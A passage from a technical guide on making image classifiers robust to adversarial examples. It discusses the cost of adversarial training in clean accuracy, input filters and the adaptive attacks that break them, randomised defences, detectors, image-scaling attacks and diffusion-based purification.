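| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A 7.6-point loss in clean accuracy would nearly triple the errors of the typical ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 comparison, from 4 in 100 images to nearly 12. A device would make these extra errors in everyday use, whether or not anyone attacked it.

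Bunzel also reports gaps of up to 29.5 points between the robust models and the best ordinary model of any design. Some of those ordinary models were trained on very large outside image datasets, so the gaps are not due to adversarial training alone. Even the matched comparisons mix models from different laboratories, with different training recipes and amounts of data.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, avoided this difficulty by training the same CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ budgets:

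| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | 0.99% at 2/255, 0.00% at 8/255 |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Here training with the smallest budget lowered clean accuracy by less than 3 points, and training with the largest lowered it by more than 12. A developer should therefore not choose 8/255 just because it is the usual benchmark setting. Mixing ordinary images into each training batch also reduced the drop in clean accuracy. With half ordinary and half attacked images at 8/255, clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%.

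### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that some tasks force this trade-off on every classifier, however much data it learns from. In their example, the correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number.

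Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean of 0.03 is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will rely on the average, since the strong feature is right only 95% of the time.

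An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. When y is +1, this moves their mean from +0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1.

The conflict arises when the strong and weak features disagree. In unaltered data this happens about 5% of the time, mostly because the strong feature is wrong. Under attack it happens 95% of the time, because the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, because the reversed weak features look exactly like natural ones from the other class.

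If the classifier follows the strong feature in a share s of these disagreements, it misclassifies 5% × s of unaltered inputs. For 99% clean accuracy, these errors cannot exceed 1%, so s is at most 20%. Under attack, the classifier is then right on at most 95% × 20% = 19% of these inputs, plus any it gets right among the remaining 5%, where both kinds of feature now point to the wrong label. It cannot gain much there, because predicting against both kinds of feature would cause many more errors on unaltered data.

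For a strong feature that is right with probability p, the general result is

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × (1 − clean accuracy)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99.5% clean accuracy can have at most 9.5%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both measures. Giving up less than 5 points of clean accuracy thus provides almost complete protection, a far better trade-off than real networks have achieved.

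### The case that the two are compatible

The proof assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong, which prevents any classifier from being both highly accurate and robust. That assumption may not hold for photographs. If every pair of images from different classes differs by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value, the regions an attacker can reach around them never overlap, so a classifier could label every point in each region correctly without losing accuracy. People also recognise most objects despite small changes, which suggests that reliable features exist.

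Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that even when a perfect classifier exists, a network may still get part of its accuracy from fragile features, and will lose that part when adversarial training removes them. The invalid CIFAR-10 images also suggest that at 8/255 the regions around some images overlap, at least as people see them.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, a 2022 paper that Bunzel cites as the case for compatibility, Pang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy to the usual definition of robust error. That definition requires the same answer everywhere within the perturbation budget, even where the true answer should change. Their larger model on RobustBench has 89.01% clean accuracy and 63.35% robust accuracy. Both figures are good for its date, but the clean accuracy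 is still well below that of an ordinary network.

The record CIFAR-10 model has 6.5 points more clean accuracy and 29.7 points more robust accuracy than the 2018 model of Mądry and colleagues. Too little data and inefficient training therefore caused much of the early models' loss of clean accuracy. But the newer model is far larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images, and a network trained without adversarial examples might also have improved with those advantages.

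Combining a robust network with an ordinary one further reduces the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of two such networks, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher than that of the best single network there, and its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower. Both robust figures come from the developers' own adaptive attack, so an outside tester might find lower ones. MixedNUTS also runs two large networks on every image, which rules it out for most embedded devices.

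These studies show that the measured loss in clean accuracy varies. Bunzel found two robust models, one of them on ImageNet, with clean accuracy about 0.4 points higher than their matched ordinary networks. These were the only two such cases among 184 matched models, so a device maker should expect some loss and measure it on the product's own images.

### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In one of their examples, the images in each class are a fixed pattern plus random noise, and the two classes have opposite patterns. One labelled image can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels per image, whatever the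 learning method.

For example, suppose the pattern has 10,000 values, each +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. A simple learner flips the signs of the examples from the other class, then averages all the examples to estimate the pattern. It labels a new image by checking whether the image is closer to the estimate or its opposite.

After one example, the estimate is mostly noise, but it still gives more than 99% clean accuracy because the small agreements over 10,000 values add up. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 pushes every value against the estimate, including the parts that are only noise, and accuracy falls to almost zero. Robust accuracy is about 78% with nine examples, because much of the noise has averaged out, and about 99% with 16.

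Photographs are much more complicated, so a developer cannot use the square-root rule to calculate how many to collect. But the rule helps explain why extra images improved adversarial training more than any other choice in the recipe, and why robust accuracy on new images can fall while the training loss is still improving.

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data is very scarce. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on handwritten digits, where training on attacked images worked like ordinary augmentation and stopped the network from relying on accidental details. The benefit faded as they added images, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. A maker with a few hundred photographs of a rare object may therefore lose less clean accuracy than the benchmark figures suggest, but the robust accuracy will probably also be low.

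### Some classes lose more than others

Average accuracy can hide a class that adversarial training barely protects. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, describes research that found large differences between classes in both clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training. Giving weaker classes more weight in the training loss can reduce these differences, but the survey reports that this lowered overall performance.

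The trade-off proof suggests one reason why adversarial training may reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. Classes that look alike may differ mainly in weak features, which adversarial training teaches the network to ignore. Speed-limit signs may therefore lose more accuracy than stop signs, because two speed-limit signs differ only in a digit or two, while a stop sign has a distinctive shape.

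A sign reader with ten equally common classes could have 70% robust accuracy overall, with 73% on each of nine classes but only 40% on the tenth. If the tenth is the stop sign, the average is dangerously misleading. The developer should report clean and robust accuracy for every class that matters to safety, with enough test images for each. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way with 50 images of a class, and about 3 with 1,000.

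### Larger budgets and other norms

The training objective doesn't reward a network for resisting changes beyond the chosen budget. Robustness is also harder to learn at larger budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave AutoAttack accuracies of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The last figure is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

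Changing the norm also matters. On an image with 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every value by about 2 brightness steps or a single value by 127. Training at ℓ∞ 8/255 includes changes of 2 steps but never one of 127. The ℓ1 norm, another common measure, adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a budget of 12 lets an attacker turn 12 values from black to white and leave the rest unchanged.

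Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet models against ℓ∞ attacks and tested them against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Vision transformers normally begin by cutting the image into square patches, but they replaced this step with a few small convolutional layers that scan the image with overlapping filters. The change improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks even more. The design of a network's first layers therefore affects how well its protection carries over to attacks it was not trained on, although the developer still has to test each norm separately.

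*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across norms for ten CIFAR-10 models. The exact figure deserves some caution because the paper lists one model's robust accuracy as 64.58%, while RobustBench lists it as 60.73%. Even a much smaller gap would matter in a product claimed to be generally robust.

### Fog, low contrast and ambiguous pictures

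Weather and poor lighting can change an image far more than a small pixel budget allows. Halving the contrast around mid-grey lowers a white pixel from 255 to about 191, a change of 64 brightness steps. Adversarial training at 8/255 covers changes of up to 8 steps, so it gives no particular reason to expect protection from a change this large, even one not chosen to mislead the network.

Researchers often test how models handle corrupted images with CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and low contrast, at five levels of severity. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained vision transformer averaged 76.16% accuracy on it, a relative drop of about 10% from the model's accuracy on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, a harder set with more classes, the same kind of model averaged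 28.01%, a relative drop of 52%.

These averages can conceal a serious weakness to one kind of damage. Fog and low contrast should be tested separately because adversarial training may make them harder to handle. A network trained to give the same output when pixel values change by up to 8 steps may also become insensitive to real differences that small. If the edge of a sign differs from its background by 12 steps in clear air but only 6 in fog, the network could miss the edge in fog. Adversarial training suits noise better because the many small changes noise makes are more like those used in training.

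Adversarial training also does not guarantee that a model divides objects into classes as people do. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust networks respond to features that make more sense to people. To test how closely such networks match human classification, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. For example, one model labelled a picture a lion and the other labelled it a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

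Each of the four models agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the judgements about pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The average had to be 50%, because the two models in each pair always gave opposite answers and exactly one of them agreed with each person. But the scores show that none of the models matched people's judgements much better than the others.

A stronger test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately unusual, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary camera images. The gap still shows that high robust accuracy does not mean a model will handle an ambiguous object sensibly.

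### Training against patches and stickers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that ordinary adversarial training gave limited protection against patterned spectacle frames on faces and stickers on stop signs, which change the pixels they cover far more than a small budget allows. The researchers kept the training loop but replaced its attack with one that covers part of the image:

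1. The attack slides a plain grey rectangle over the image and finds the position where it raises the loss most.
2. It runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle, with no small limit on the changes.
3. The developer updates the weights so that the network gives the correct label despite the rectangle.

Networks trained this way resisted the spectacle frames and stickers much better, although neither is a plain rectangle. They had probably learned to rely on several parts of an object, so covering one part was not enough to change the classification.

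Searching for the rectangle's position adds to the training time. If a 20×20 rectangle moves in steps of 10 pixels across a 96×96 image, it has 64 possible positions, and each needs a forward pass. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik reduced this work by using the gradient to pick a few promising positions first. The developer must also choose the size of the rectangle in advance, and a larger sticker, or several at once, may still fool the model. The method cannot identify a sign when the sticker hides the only part that distinguishes it, such as the first digit of a speed limit.

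### Training on several attacks at once

Developers can try to close these gaps by including every expected attack in training. For each image, they can run all the attacks and train on the one that causes the highest loss, or train on all the results and average their losses. Using the highest loss concentrates training on the network's weakest point. Averaging makes training steadier but can leave the network poorly defended against one of the attacks.

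Training against several attacks takes much more computation than training against one. With three attacks of seven steps each, choosing the worst one takes 22 forward and backward passes per batch, including the weight update, plus three forward passes to compare the results. The basic loop, with one seven-step attack, takes eight. Training therefore takes almost three times as long as with the basic loop, and more than 20 times as long as ordinary training.

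The larger drawback is often lower accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that networks trained on several attacks resisted each one less well than networks trained on that attack alone. They also proved that some combinations of attacks are impossible to resist together.

The proof builds on the example with one strong feature and many weak ones. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all the weak features but not the strong one. The proof adds an ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2, which can change the strong feature from +1 to −1 but has far too little budget to reverse 10,000 weak features.

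A classifier may see a strong feature of −1 and weak features that point to +1. The true label may be +1, if the ℓ1 attacker reversed the strong feature, or equally −1, if the ℓ∞ attacker reversed the weak ones. The inputs look the same in both cases, so either label will be wrong in one of them. No classifier can therefore exceed 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, against an attacker who can use either method. A classifier can easily resist either attacker alone by using the features that the attacker cannot reverse.

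The conflict may be less sharp on real images, so the practical loss depends on the task and the attacks. A developer should first train a separate network for each attack in the threat model and record its clean and robust accuracy. Comparing these networks with one trained against all the attacks shows how much protection is lost as attacks are added. For a traffic-sign camera, a rectangle attack and a small ℓ∞ budget may be worth combining, because the threat model allows stickers and uses the ℓ∞ budget as a minimum check. An ℓ1 attack that changes a dozen isolated pixels is hard to carry out from the roadside, and training against it would take time and reduce accuracy for little benefit.

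## Simple input filters such as compression, smoothing and rounding

A developer who wants to avoid the drawbacks of adversarial training may instead clean each image before the network receives it. Simple filters do this with ordinary image processing and no learning. They stop many attacks whose designers did not know about the filter, but few whose designers did.

### How the filters work

A brightness value normally has 256 possible levels. Rounding keeps fewer, such as 16 or 8, and moves each value to the nearest remaining level, which is meant to erase small changes.

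JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine detail. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the step is 16 and the strength is 35, which JPEG rounds to 32. If an attack raises the strength to 39, JPEG still returns 32 and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 41, JPEG returns 48, so a change of 6 in the strength changes the output by 16. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls JPEG a natural defence because ordinary image viewers already include it.

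Median smoothing replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, often a 3×3 square. If one of nine values near 100 jumps to 255, the median barely moves. If an attack raises all nine by 8, the median also rises by 8. So the filter removes isolated dots but not broad patterns. It also erases any line one pixel wide, which could be a stroke of a digit on a distant speed-limit sign.

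**Bilateral smoothing.** Here each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights

exp(−distance² / 2σₛ²) × exp(−brightness difference² / 2σᵣ²)

With σᵣ = 20 brightness steps, a neighbouring pixel that differs by 8 keeps 92% of its weight, while one that differs by 100 keeps almost none. The filter averages away faint noise and keeps strong edges, but it also blurs faint edges, such as the outline of a sign in fog.

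**Total-variation minimisation.** Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, discarded about half the pixel values at random and looked for the smoothest image z that fits the rest:

minimise ‖M·(z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z)

M is 1 for each value kept and 0 for each one discarded, and TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Discarding values removes the part of the attack they contained, and the second term smooths what remains. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that this slows the classifier because the filter has to solve an optimisation problem for every image.

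Guo and colleagues also tested image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from 5×5 patches of clean photographs. Their database held a million patches, or about 75 MB of pixel data, far more than a microcontroller can store.

**Random resizing and cropping.** One defence enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331×331 black frame, which gives 12,528 possible results. Guo and colleagues instead cut 30 random 90×90 squares from each 224×224 image, enlarged them and averaged the network's 30 predictions. Both methods move the perturbation relative to the network's filters.

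### What rounding does to a perturbation

Sixteen evenly spaced levels between 0 and 255 lie 17 steps apart, at 0, 17, 34 and so on. An attack that adds 8 to a pixel value has one of two effects, depending on where the value starts. Between 17 and 33, for example:

- Values of 17 and 26 to 33 round to the same level before and after the change, so rounding absorbs the attack in 9 of 17 cases.
- Values of 18 to 25 round to 17 before the change and 34 after it, so the attack causes a jump of 17 in the other 8 cases.

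The average shift is (9 × 0 + 8 × 17) / 17 = 8, the same as without the filter. The linear detector in the first section adds up thousands of pixel values, so rounding would leave the attack's effect on its total almost unchanged.

An attacker who knows the rounding levels can get the same result with a smaller change. Nine of the 17 values cannot reach the next level within the budget, so the attacker does not change them. The other eight need to move only 1 to 8 steps, to the midpoint between levels. The average change to the image falls from 8 steps to about 2, while the average shift after rounding stays at 8.

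Rounding works better on images that are mostly pure black and white, such as handwritten digits. Pixel values of 0 and 255 are already rounding levels, so the filter removes any change to them of up to 8 steps. Good results on digits are therefore poor evidence that rounding will protect a model that processes camera images.

An attack can survive JPEG compression if the attacker puts the perturbation into coarse patterns, which JPEG stores more precisely than fine detail. For example, brightening a whole 8×8 block by 8 levels changes the coefficient for its flat pattern by 64. At quality 75, the standard rounding step is only 8 for that coefficient, compared with about 50 for the finest detail, so the change survives rounding.

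### The cost in clean accuracy

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the benefits and drawbacks of simple filters at many settings. The tests used a vision-language model that looks at a web-shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker tries to make the model choose a wrong product by changing each pixel value in that product's photo by up to 64/255, which is enough for a person to notice. In the table, the attacker knows the model but not the filter.

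| Filter | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 95 | 1.0 | 28.3% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% |
| Rounding to 16 levels | −0.5 | 26.7% |
| Rounding to 8 levels | 3.0 | 36.7% |
| Rounding to 4 levels | 10.0 | 35.0% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% |
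| Random noise, standard deviation 32/255 | 6.5 | 48.3% |

Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages, so accuracy was at most 28.3%. The mildest settings barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs but gave little or no protection. Rounding to 4 levels lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 10 points and protected no better than rounding to 8. The attack figures come from only 60 pages and have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so small differences between rows could be due to chance.

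Retraining the network on filtered images can reduce the loss of clean accuracy that filters cause. Guo and colleagues did this with ResNet-50, which has about 76% clean accuracy on ImageNet without a filter. After retraining, its clean accuracy was 65.41% with random crops, 66.29% with total-variation minimisation and 69.66% with quilting. These losses of 6 to 11 points are similar to those from adversarial training.

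The loss of accuracy from filtering also depends on how much the task relies on fine detail. A developer should therefore measure it on the product's own images, with separate results for small or distant objects, which a filter is most likely to obscure.

### Results before and after the attacker adapts

In 2017, simple filters seemed to outperform adversarial training. Guo and colleagues attacked their retrained networks with four methods, and the filtered networks kept between 31% and 50% accuracy. Against one method, DeepFool, the network with random crops kept 44.92% accuracy, compared with 1.84% for an adversarially trained network.

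The comparison gave the filters an advantage because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but did not know that the other networks had filters. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this difference. The adversarially trained network had also been trained on one-step attacks, and such training often fails to protect against stronger attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* repeated the test with an attacker who knew about the filters. It used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for the steps that have no useful gradient and expectation over transformation (EOT) for the random ones. The table includes these results and those of a similar comparison that Lin and colleagues made in 2026. The first column gives accuracy under attacks not designed for the complete defence, and the second gives it under an adaptive attack.

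| Defence | Weaker attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest filters of Guo and colleagues | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The rows use different models, tasks and budgets, so figures can be compared only within a row. The first row uses the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. In the second, the developers had prepared their attack for only a few of the possible sizes and positions, and called a broader attack "computationally impossible".

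The 2026 attack on JPEG took 60 steps per page, starting from the perturbation that the uninformed attacker had already made. Accuracy fell below the 20% expected from guessing among five products because the attacker was steering the model towards one wrong choice. The exact percentages do not apply to a small camera, because the model is far larger than an embedded classifier and the budget is large. However, an attacker can use the same method against any camera by running its filter on a computer and optimising through it.

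An attacker does not need to know a filter's exact settings. Lin and colleagues prepared some perturbations to survive random compression, resizing, noise and blur. They then halved the resolution of each altered photo, compressed it at quality 75 and enlarged it again. The prepared perturbations succeeded on 37 of 60 pages before this treatment and on 31 afterwards. Perturbations made only of coarse patterns fell from 41 successes to 2, so most of the resistance came from preparing for the processing.

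A filter offers some protection against an attacker who prepares for the wrong conditions. In another test, the model answered questions about text in photographs under attacks of 8/255. With JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. It fell to 57.1% when Lin and colleagues added an attack prepared for qualities of 10 to 95, compared with 22.8% without a filter.

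*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a case in which the defender adds the perturbation and the attacker applies the filter. Some people perturb their photographs to stop image generators from learning their faces. Repeated bilateral smoothing, followed by another edge-preserving filter, removed the protection. Anyone who wants to misuse the photographs can choose a filter after they are published, whereas a device maker has to ship the filter before attackers choose their perturbations.

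### Why a filter cannot escape the problem

Let g be a fixed filter and f the classifier behind it. The device computes

h(x) = f(g(x))

The function h takes an image and returns a label, so it is a classifier. An attacker can search for adversarial examples for h just as for f.

Any classifier that uses more than one label, with or without a filter, must give different labels to some pair of images within 8/255 of each other. Suppose it labels one image "stop" and another "speed limit". Their pixel values differ by at most 255 steps, so 32 moves of at most 8 steps per value can turn one image into the other. The label must change during at least one of these moves, and the images just before and after that move form such a pair.

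However, the images along such a path may be meaningless blends, so the argument does not prove that ordinary photographs are vulnerable. It does show that adding a filter does not remove the need to measure how many photographs lie close to a change of label. A filter can help against an informed attacker only if it brings altered images closer together without also merging real classes, or if the classifier is already robust to what gets through.

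Filters that contain a neural network have the same weakness. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that developers usually train such filters on adversarial examples made without the filter, so the filter doesn't learn to resist attacks on itself. In the paper, attacking the complete system during training improved robustness to adaptive attacks. This still requires adversarial training, but of the filter rather than the classifier.

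### Whether randomness helps

The argument above assumes a fixed filter. If the filter changes at random for every image, the attacker cannot know which version it will face. Guo and colleagues considered this randomness "particularly crucial" to a strong defence.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most random filters vary too little to stop even ordinary PGD. Earlier attacks had used EOT to average over many random versions at each step. Gao and colleagues left this out and used one version per step:

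| Defence | Gradient computations with averaging | Success | Gradient computations without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters of Guo and colleagues | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

PGD already averages over the randomness because each step uses a new random version of the filter. For the first defence, Gao and colleagues also used much smaller steps, so that no single version could move the attack far in the wrong direction.

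Making a filter more random makes the attack harder but also causes the classifier to make more errors. Developers usually respond by training the network on randomly filtered images until it gives the same answer for every version of the filter. A network that fully achieves this behaves as if the filter were absent, so the filter no longer makes the attack harder.

Gao and colleagues proved this trade-off for a simple task. The input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +1 for one class or −1 for the other. The classifier chooses the class by the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 to x before classification. Retraining then moves the classifier's boundary to correct for the mean, and a majority vote over many random draws cancels the remaining randomness.

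If the added number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift x by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

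Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defence seems to help at first but loses its advantage as clean accuracy recovers. The last column counts all inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack, and there the defence never helps. The third column excludes many inputs near the boundary because the random number makes the classifier get them wrong even without an attack. A developer should therefore be wary of results that report robustness only for images the defended model first classified correctly.

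The proof covers one artificial task, but Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern on photographs, where robustness fell after they trained the network on randomly filtered images. Complexity can also hide a weakness. Their summary of the work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), describes BaRT, a defence that uses 25 kinds of random transformation and took other researchers three years to break.

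Randomness makes the model's answers noisy, which makes attacks harder for someone who can only query it a limited number of times. This is little help for a camera that an attacker can buy and query at home. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that random defences can be more vulnerable to persistent attackers, and that many work just as well without randomness.

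The effect of randomising the filter for each frame depends on the attacker's goal. It gives an attacker many chances to make a traffic-sign camera detect a false sign at least once, but it also gives the camera many chances to detect a real sign that an attacker is trying to hide. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they have a principled reason to use it. A developer should also test the defence without randomness, and keep the randomness only if it improves the result under an adaptive attack.

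### Using filters to reject images

A filter can also serve as an alarm. Feature squeezing runs the network on the original image and on one or more filtered copies, such as a rounded one and a smoothed one. It then compares the lists of class probabilities:

score = largest value, over all filters g, of ‖p(x) − p(g(x))‖₁

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. If a two-class network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.2 on the rounded copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. The device rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets so that the device rejects only a small share of ordinary images, such as 5%.

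An attacker who knows the filters looks for an image that gets the same wrong label in every version. With one filter, this means minimising

L(θ, x′, y*) + L(θ, g(x′), y*)

where y* is the wrong label. Adding more filters adds more terms to the sum but does not change the method. *Obfuscated Gradients* cites earlier evidence that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

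Rejection also has to suit the device. It helps against a false speed-limit sign, because the camera can ignore the frame. But if the attacker wants to hide a stop sign, making the camera reject every frame works as well as causing a wrong label.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that is robust within a budget of ε can be turned into an equally robust classifier for half that budget. The two tasks are therefore closely related, even though a detector does not need to know the right label.

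Suppose the detector works on an image x. It accepts x with the correct label, and for every image within ε of x it either gives the correct label or rejects. Now an attacker changes x to x′, using a budget of ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts.
2. It returns the label of the first one it finds.

The search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, which is within ε/2 of x, so that image is within ε of x. The detector has also accepted the image, so its label must be correct.

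This classifier would be too slow to run. With ε/2 = 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a small image can take up to 17 levels, so the classifier would have to search up to 17³⁰⁷² images. But the proof is useful for checking claims about detectors. If a developer reported that a detector was robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255, the proof would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy exists at 8/255, where the best on RobustBench has 73.71%. The developer's claim could be true, since the implied classifier would be impossibly slow, but a weak test is a much more likely explanation. Tramèr found that claims of this kind had been made for most of the published detectors he examined.

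### When the resizing step is the target

Resizing is itself a filter, and an image-scaling attack exploits it to give the network a different picture from the one a person sees at full size.

The attack works because some resizing methods discard most pixels. To shrink a 960×960 frame to 96×96, the nearest-neighbour method keeps one pixel from each 10×10 square. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels, 1% of the frame, controls everything the network receives. A person looking at the full frame sees the original scene with faint dots. Bilinear resizing, as many software libraries implement it, uses four pixels from each square at this scale, so the attacker needs to change 4% of the frame.

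Filters placed after the resizing step cannot help, because by then the hidden picture is an ordinary, clean-looking image. Adversarial training does not help either if the hidden picture shows a real object of the attacker's chosen class.

The remedy is a resizing method that averages all 100 pixels in each square. Changing one pixel, even from black to white, then moves the average by less than 3 steps. To make a large difference, the attacker has to alter most of the square, which makes the hidden picture visible. The developer should resize the training images with the same method, so that the network receives the same kind of picture in training and in use.

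The attack also requires control over individual pixels, which an attacker has if they can write to the sensor bus or upload a photograph to a door lock that recognises faces. A printed sign does not give that control, because the lens blurs fine dots and each pixel samples a different part of the sign as the car moves. The attack is therefore outside the threat model for the traffic-sign camera, but averaging is still sensible there because it also reduces ordinary sensor noise.

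## Cleaning inputs with generative models and with random noise

Unlike rounding and smoothing, purification uses knowledge of what real scenes look like. It rebuilds each image before classification with a generative model that has learned this from many examples. Early purifiers used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones, or variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that. Attackers only partly broke one of these early purifiers, Defense-GAN, in 2018. Most recent purifiers use diffusion models, which, according to *DiffAttack* (2023), had the best robustness reported for purification up to then.

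### How DiffPure rebuilds an image

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a purifier called DiffPure. It works in two stages. First, it mixes the image x′ with random noise:

noisy image = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z

Here z holds one standard normal random number for each pixel value. The developer chooses α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise. In the second stage, a network trained on clean images estimates the noise in the picture. DiffPure removes a little of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats these steps until the noise level reaches zero. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The developer needs no adversarial examples and does not have to retrain the classifier.

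A lower α hides more of the attack but also more of the picture. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. With α = 0.9, mixing reduces this to 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the noise hides the attack at any single pixel. Across all 3,072 values of a small image, however, the attack's changes add up while the noise mostly cancels out, and the total shift in the attack's direction is still about ten times the standard deviation of the noise. With α = 0.1, that ratio drops to about 1.2, but the noise obscures most of the picture, and the model may rebuild a different object.

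Nie and colleagues proved two results about this compromise. Adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, although the theorem does not give the rate. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the original image and the purified one. This limit is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is lowest when DiffPure adds no noise. It shows how much the noise can alter the image, but it does not prove that purification removes the attack. A developer has to find a good noise level by experiment.

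One alternative is to set the strength of purification separately for each input. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, did this for software that recognises synthetic speech by faint traces in the sound. Strong purification erases those traces, while weak purification can leave the attack in place. Their system first purifies each recording lightly. If this changes the detector's score a lot, the system purifies the recording more strongly. Otherwise, it passes on the original. In their own tests, the system also withstood an adaptive attack.

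### How better gradients lowered the scores

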